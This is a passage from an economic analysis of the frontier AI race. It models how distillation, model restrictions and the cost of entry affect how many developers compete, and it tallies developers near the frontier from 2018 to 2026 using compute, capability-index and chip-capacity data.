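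These results depend on some strange features of the model. At β = 0.5, the distiller wins 60% of the time, because copied progress adds to its own without limit. It would still win a third of the time if it did no research. The model also predicts that both sides spend the same amount, but in Epoch AI's comparison the leaders' compute budgets are around ten times those of the Chinese developers.

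Using the real budgets helps a little. Suppose a distiller has a tenth of the leader's compute, and copying makes that compute worth three to five times as much. Then β is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the distiller has a 23% to 33% chance of winning, compared with 9% without copying. But most of that chance still comes from work the leader has already done.

### When copying stops at the teacher's level

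A more realistic model limits how far copying can take a distiller. Let R be the level of the leader's best released model, and suppose the prize goes to whoever makes the next large advance beyond R. A distiller can reach R cheaply by copying, but it has nothing above R to copy. If x and y now stand for spending on progress beyond R, the distiller wins with probability y/(x + y).

A pure copier chooses its own budget and would gain from winning, but it spends nothing beyond R, so its chance of winning is zero and it fails condition 3. Each new release raises R and gives it more to copy, but by the time it has copied that release, the leader has moved on. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that immediately knew how to reproduce a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own. At the frontier's usual speed, it would finish 3.5 ECI points behind.

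A distiller can still overtake its teacher by adding its own research. Lambert notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a time, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. In the model, such a distiller has a positive y and competes like any other contestant. If its costs equal the leader's, each spends 0.25V, and copying no longer reduces total effort.

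Like open weights, distillation can make entry cheaper, which can even raise total effort. If distillation cuts a newcomer's entry cost from 0.25V to 0.083V, a third contestant joins the first two, and spending on the contest rises from 0.5V to 0.67V. Distillation therefore lowers total effort when it substitutes for research at the frontier, and raises it when it only helps a developer get there.

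A pure copier can affect the race without being able to win it. Suppose the winning model would earn $100 billion, spread evenly over two years, and the runner-up $30 billion. If a cheap copy appears after six months and takes a third of the winner's sales from then on, the winner loses $25 billion. The prize falls from $70 billion to $45 billion, and each of two equal leaders spends $11.25 billion instead of $17.5 billion. Delaying the copy by another six months would be worth over $8 billion to the winner, so leaders have good reason to react to copiers. (As with open-weight followers, a copy that took its sales from the runner-up would make the prize larger.)

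None of the accused developers seems to rely only on copying. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they only reproduced other people's models. Lambert thinks Chinese developers have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, judging by their published research.

Excluding every developer accused of copying would shrink the list of developers within six months of the frontier in August 2026 from four to two, and the twelve-month list from ten to six, all of them American. Those six include Thinking Machines, which learned from Kimi K2.5 with permission. Permission matters for law and policy but doesn't affect a developer's chance of winning, so a rule that excluded Moonshot for learning from Claude would also have to exclude Thinking Machines. It makes more sense to count all of them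 and adjust their chances for how far their scores depend on other developers' releases.

### When leaders hold models back

Restrictions on some leading models in 2026 offer a way to test how much copying matters. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview from April, and the June export order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If followers depend on copying, they should fall further behind when they lose access to the best models.

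The frontier gains about seven ECI points in six months. Under the model with a ceiling, if the leader released nothing in that time, a pure copier would make no progress and fall seven points further behind. A developer that got a third of its progress from copying would fall only 2.3 points further behind. An effect that small could easily go undetected in half a year of data, since the 90% interval for the average gap up to October 2025 ran from 0 to 14 points.

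The evidence so far is thin. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the open-weight lag widened slightly between October 2025 and early 2026. The copying theory predicts a widening, but the 2026 measurements began three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and ended before the June order. Kimi K3, released in July, was about four to six months behind by scaling01's estimates, which shows no sudden widening. But Moonshot could have collected most of its training data before the restrictions.

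The test has other problems:

- **Missing scores.** If a leader withholds a model and nobody publishes its scores, a follower that catches up with the last released model appears to have no lag at all. The measured lag could then shrink while the real one grows.
- **Other teachers.** Followers can still learn from older American models and from one another's open ones. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.
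- **Chips.** US chip controls also slow Chinese developers, and Lawfare cites the delayed release of DeepSeek V4 as evidence. A wider lag might have nothing to do with copying.
- **Adaptation.** Interconnected expects the loss of American teachers to be a temporary setback, because Chinese companies would start selling the missing data. If so, the lag would widen and then recover.

MiniMax's quick switch to a new version of Claude is better evidence that distillers value access to the latest model, though it doesn't show how much they gain from it. A more precise test would compare different abilities. When leaders restrict advanced hacking skills but keep selling ordinary coding help, followers that rely on copying should fall behind in hacking first. Kimi K3's failure to take control of Chrome fits that prediction, but it could also reflect a general weakness at long, difficult tasks.

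## How the count changed from 2018 to 2026

The counts since 2018 show that far more developers could match the previous year's best model than the current year's. We would expect this if copying helps developers catch up more than it helps them get ahead, though copying is only one of the reasons for it.

The table below uses three tests. A developer is near the largest training run if it has finished one at least about a third as big. The table doesn't use the 10% rule because there is no full list of runs below 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer is within six months on capability if its best model is at least as good as the model that led six months earlier. It has held the record if one of its models has had the top ECI score, counting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Countries are those of the parent companies, and an empty cell means there isn't enough data for a figure.

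| Date | Near the largest training run | Within six months on capability | Have held the record | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 1 | | | 1 |
| End of 2020 | 2 | 2 | | 1 |
| End of 2022 | 1 | | | 1 |
| End of 2024 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 September 2026 | | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Data from Kumar and Manning provide a rough check on the compute column. The largest model took about 78% of the training compute for all notable models released in 2018, 46% in 2020, 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2024. At most one, two, six and ten developers, respectively, could therefore have trained at the largest scale in those years. The limit of six for 2022 is higher than the table's figure because the table includes GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished but not released.

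### 2018–2019: the first large language models

By the end of 2018, DeepMind had done the largest training runs, for models that played Go. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Nobody published another model with similar training compute until 2020.

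The language models that began today's race were smaller. OpenAI released GPT in June 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019, Google released BERT in October 2018, and Facebook released RoBERTa in 2019. GPT generated text, while BERT and RoBERTa analysed it. No common scale covers all these models, so the capability column is empty for 2018.

It is also doubtful that these developers were in a contest. ResNet-101, which used 78% of 2018's compute, was an image-recognition model and did not compete with GPT. Condition 4 requires rivals to react to one another, and Google did not fully commit to GPT-style models until later.

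### 2020–2022: GPT-3 and its reproductions

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traces how other developers reached the same level.

DeepMind was the first to build a better model than GPT-3. It finished the model, Gopher, in December 2020 but didn't publish it until a year later, so an outsider at the end of 2020 would have counted one developer at the frontier when there were two. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and that OpenAI had held back GPT-3 for four months.

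DeepMind and Google already had enough chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3 before it came out. Cottier concludes that they had not realised how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published its results, another developer would have needed about six months to discover the same thing, with a range of one to 18 months. A count based on resources alone would have included Google before it was seriously trying to win.

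By early 2022, developers had built at least nine models of GPT-3's kind, mostly by making small changes to published methods. In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself. BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face organised, then released BLOOM, and Tsinghua University and Zhipu released GLM-130B. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried and failed to replicate GPT-3.

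Meta paid far less than OpenAI had:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips account for much of the saving, because the Nvidia A100s that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s used to train GPT-3. Published research and open-source software also made the work easier. Even so, Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or state laboratory had built such a model on its own. Compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. He estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with a compute budget of $2 million. With $10 million, a developer could make more mistakes and would need only about four people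 with some experience of training large models.

However, developers that matched GPT-3 were still behind the frontier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months after Meta published its replica of GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 70 times as much as GPT-3 and about eight times as much as PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. By the end of 2022, more developers than ever could build a model like GPT-3, but no other developer is known to have used nearly as much compute as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

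### 2023–2024: GPT-4 and those who matched it

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no other developer matched it for almost a year. At the end of 2023, the best model from another developer on Epoch AI's index was Anthropic's Claude Instant, which scored 121.1 compared with GPT-4's 126.2. The frontier was rising by about six points a year, so Anthropic was ten months behind. Inflection had trained two models with about half of GPT-4's compute, but it left the race in March 2024, just as others were catching up.

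According to Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the first model from another developer to beat OpenAI's original GPT-4 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, introduced in February 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came out at about the same time. By the end of the year, Willison counted 18 organisations with models above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. GPT-4 had fallen to around 70th place.

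On Epoch's index, only nine developers had passed GPT-4 by then: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Of the others on Willison's list, Amazon scored too low and some have no score from that period. The list also includes groups that had never trained a large model from scratch, such as the start-up Nexusflow and researchers at Princeton University, who fine-tuned other developers' open models. An organisation could therefore be on the list without being able to build a model like GPT-4 itself.

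Far fewer developers were near the frontier at the time. Six developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had a model at least as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had led six months earlier. Microsoft qualified with Phi-4, a small model trained largely on synthetic data. Phi-4 scored 131.0, above the cut-off of 130, but its 90% interval extends down to 125.3.

Even a count of six may be too high. OpenAI's o1, the leading model, was two weeks old and scored 142.7, while Google, in second place, had 135.2. The frontier had recently been rising by 14 points a year, so Google was more than six months behind and OpenAI was alone at the frontier. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, which it released the following April.

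Training compute gives a much higher count for the end of 2024 because the largest runs had not grown for a year. The biggest known run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, which Google had announced in December 2023. During that year, ByteDance, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and Zhipu joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with runs at least a third as large. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its biggest gains by training models to reason, which didn't require a larger initial run.

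xAI then trained Grok-3 with nine times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and by mid-2025 the count had fallen from nine to two. The number above the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP still rose, to twelve, including the departed Inflection.

### 2025–2026: reasoning models and gigawatt data centres

Other developers copied the idea of a reasoning model much faster than they had matched GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own within ten weeks, Alibaba followed eight days later, and Google released one before Christmas. Willison (2025) describes reasoning as a signature feature of models from nearly every other major laboratory.

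The number of developers near the frontier rose and fell without a clear trend. The next table compares two ways of applying a six-month limit to Epoch's scores. The first counts developers that match the model that led six months earlier. The second counts developers that trail the frontier by no more than it gains in six months, which was three points before September 2024 and has been seven since.

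| Date | Match the leader of six months before | Within six months' worth of points |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-2024 | 3 | 3 |
| End of 2024 | 6 | 1 |
| Mid-2025 | 3 | 5 |
| End of 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| End of March 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| Mid-2026 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 September 2026 | 5 | 6 |

The two rules disagree most just after a sudden advance, as they did at the end of 2024. When the leader's score jumps, the gap in points widens immediately, but the rule based on the leader from six months earlier isn't affected until six months later.

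The count rose from two to six in the summer of 2026 because of four releases. At the end of June, only OpenAI and Anthropic were within seven points of the top. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max on 2 August, xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August. DeepSeek and Meta each missed the cut-off by about 0.3 points, and xAI missed it by 0.07 points under the matching rule. These differences are too small to be meaningful because the 90% intervals are about four points wide.

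None of those four companies had stopped competing in June, so I would not use a count from a single day in a contest model. Counting every developer that came within seven points of the leader at any time in the year to 1 September 2026 gives eight: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI and xAI. With eight equal contestants, the lottery contest predicts total spending of 0.875V, compared with 0.5V for the two counted in June.

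Meta's record shows why the longer window helps. It passed GPT-4 in July 2024, but its Llama 4 models were over a year behind the leader in 2025. It returned in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which was six points behind the leader. Mistral also passed GPT-4 in July 2024 but did not keep up. Its April 2026 model, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored about as well as o1 had 16 months earlier, so France is one of the three countries at the end of 2024 but not one of the two in 2026.

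Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the record on Epoch's index. Google took it for the first time in March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept it for 16 days. Between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, OpenAI led for 1,020 days, Anthropic for 208 and Google for 39. (Some of these leads are too small to be certain. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and their intervals overlap almost completely.)

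A separate count for March 2026 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Arena's votes. Four companies were within 25 points of one another: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of d points means that voters should prefer the leader's answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI corresponds to winning 53% of votes. In early 2023, OpenAI's 205-point lead over Google corresponded to winning 76%.

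The same four companies passed both six-month tests on Epoch's index at the end of March 2026, which makes the count of four more convincing. However, OpenAI was first on Epoch's index and last of the four on Arena. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena ranking by adapting to the site.

The report's chart of eight selected developers puts Alibaba fifth, with 1,449 points, but it omits ByteDance and Zhipu, two Chinese developers whose best models scored higher, at 1,464 and 1,454. With a slightly wider cut-off, such as 50 points, counting from the chart would give four companies instead of six.

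Later releases moved the cut-off again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 174 in November, which put the six-month line at about 167. No model on Epoch's list had reached that score by 1 September. Other developers' autumn models could reach the new line, as the July and August releases reached an earlier one.

### Catching up gets cheaper while leading gets more expensive

The number of developers that can match an old frontier has grown faster with each generation of models. The next table shows how many other developers had matched each of three OpenAI models on Epoch's index after a given time. Empty cells are for dates after 1 September 2026.

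| Model (release date) | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 2 | 6 | 10 | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 | 9 | | |

Only Google and Anthropic matched o1 within six months of its release, and the same was true of GPT-5. Many more developers caught up with each model between six and 12 months after release, though tuning to the benchmarks may explain some of this.

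Counts of models show the same contrast. By Kumar and Manning's figures, the number of notable models above 10²³ FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 9 in 2021, 29 in 2022 and 54 in 2023, while the number within about a factor of three of the largest training run was 3, 4, 5 and 5. Rahman and colleagues report that, at every scale they studied, one developer trained the first model and others followed at an increasing rate.

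Costs explain much of this. By the end of 2023, the cost of a run of 10²³ FLOP had fallen to only hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Rahman and colleagues, while the cost of leading rose. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a forum post, puts the price of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024, $7–11 billion in 2025 and $35–45 billion in 2026, when the standard became a data centre using a gigawatt of power. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025.

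Meta's replica of GPT-3, built two years later, cost about a seventh as much as the original, while the price of a frontier system rose almost sevenfold from 2024 to 2026. If both rates applied at once, a developer aiming only to match the frontier of two years ago would pay about 2% of what the leader pays now. This is only a rough guide, because the rates come from different periods and the first is for a training run while the second is for a whole data centre.

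The entry model shows how the rising cost of entry affects the number of contestants. Suppose the prize, V, is worth $1 trillion and n equal contestants each expect V/n² before subtracting the entry cost. Twelve contestants can then expect to at least break even if entry costs $6 billion, but only five can if it costs $40 billion. If the prize also grew sevenfold, 13 could. Under the model, the number at the frontier therefore stays roughly steady if investors' estimates of the prize have risen about as fast as the cost of competing. The calculation probably overstates the barrier to entry, because a developer can rent out chips it no longer needs, as SpaceX has done.

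The forum post counted five companies that both had frontier computing in mid-2025 and were trying to build AGI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Its author thought only Google and OpenAI were certain to keep up in 2026. In a reply about Safe Superintelligence, the author argued that even a company with a major breakthrough would need at least a year to build its own system, and that rivals might copy the idea before then.

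That argument has been more accurate about which developers would lead than about which would come close. No developer outside the list of five has held the record, but Moonshot and Alibaba, neither of which was listed, came within about six points of the frontier in the summer of 2026.

The total has stayed steady even though many of the developers have changed. Epoch's table lists 16 developers that released models in 2023, and only seven of them also have a model from 2026: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The other nine include 01.AI, Baichuan, Databricks and Stability AI. A developer with no 2026 model in the table hasn't necessarily given up, and Microsoft hasn't, but most of the nine no longer try to build models that could lead. Moonshot, MiniMax, xAI and Thinking Machines have since joined.

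### The effective number of contestants

Unlike a head count, the effective number requires a share for each contestant, which could be based on computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five American developers owned or rented in December 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two.

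| Developer | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 0.996 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.615 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The squared shares sum to 0.222, which gives an effective number of 4.5, and the lottery contest predicts total spending of 0.78V.

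Adding small followers changes this very little. Suppose ten more developers each have 1% of the enlarged total. The head count triples to 15, but the effective number rises only to 5.5:

| Case | Head count | Effective number | All spend together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers | 5 | 4.5 | 0.78V |
| Ten followers join, with 1% each | 15 | 5.5 | 0.82V |
| Two stronger rivals join, with 10% each | 7 | 6.2 | 0.84V |
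| SpaceXAI rents 220,000 chips to Anthropic | 5 | 4.3 | 0.77V |

Treating the 15 developers as equals gives a predicted total spending of 0.93V instead of 0.82V. Two rivals with a 10% share each raise the effective number more than ten with 1% each, so assessing the strongest followers correctly matters more than finding all the weak ones. The last row counts each chip in Colossus 1 as one H100 and is otherwise unchanged. The deal slightly concentrates the race even though no developer joins or leaves.

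The wide intervals are a minor problem. Within them, the most unequal combination of developers' capacities gives an effective number of 3.6, and the most equal gives 4.9. An error in one developer's capacity partly cancels out because it changes the total as well as that developer's share.

The omission of Chinese developers is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says the project began with American companies because its researchers knew them best, and that they also plan to cover leading Chinese laboratories. The 1% in the example is realistic for MiniMax and Zhipu, which together spent less than a tenth as much as Anthropic on compute in 2025. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Moonshot. Alibaba has a large cloud business and could have much more.

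It is also uncertain whether computing capacity is a good stand-in for the chance of winning. A developer's capacity includes the chips that serve its customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Other measures produce very different shares:

| Source of the shares | Effective number | All spend together |
|---|---|---|
| Days holding the record since March 2023 | 1.5 | 0.32V |
| Computing capacity in December 2025 | 4.5 | 0.78V |
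| Notable models released in 2025 | 10 | 0.90V |

The last row uses the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, led by OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. This measure is the weakest of the three because a small model can be notable without bringing its developer closer to the frontier. Counting days holding the record has the opposite fault, because a developer that is always a close second scores zero. Capacity is the most useful of the three because it measures what a developer can put into its next model.

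At the end of 2025, Meta's best score on Epoch's index was 22 points below the leader's, or about 19 months of progress at the usual rate, so any capability test would have excluded it. But Meta also had 16% of the five developers' computing capacity, and four months later it was back within six points of the frontier. The capacity data also has limits, since it did not include Moonshot, which came within about five points of the frontier in July 2026.
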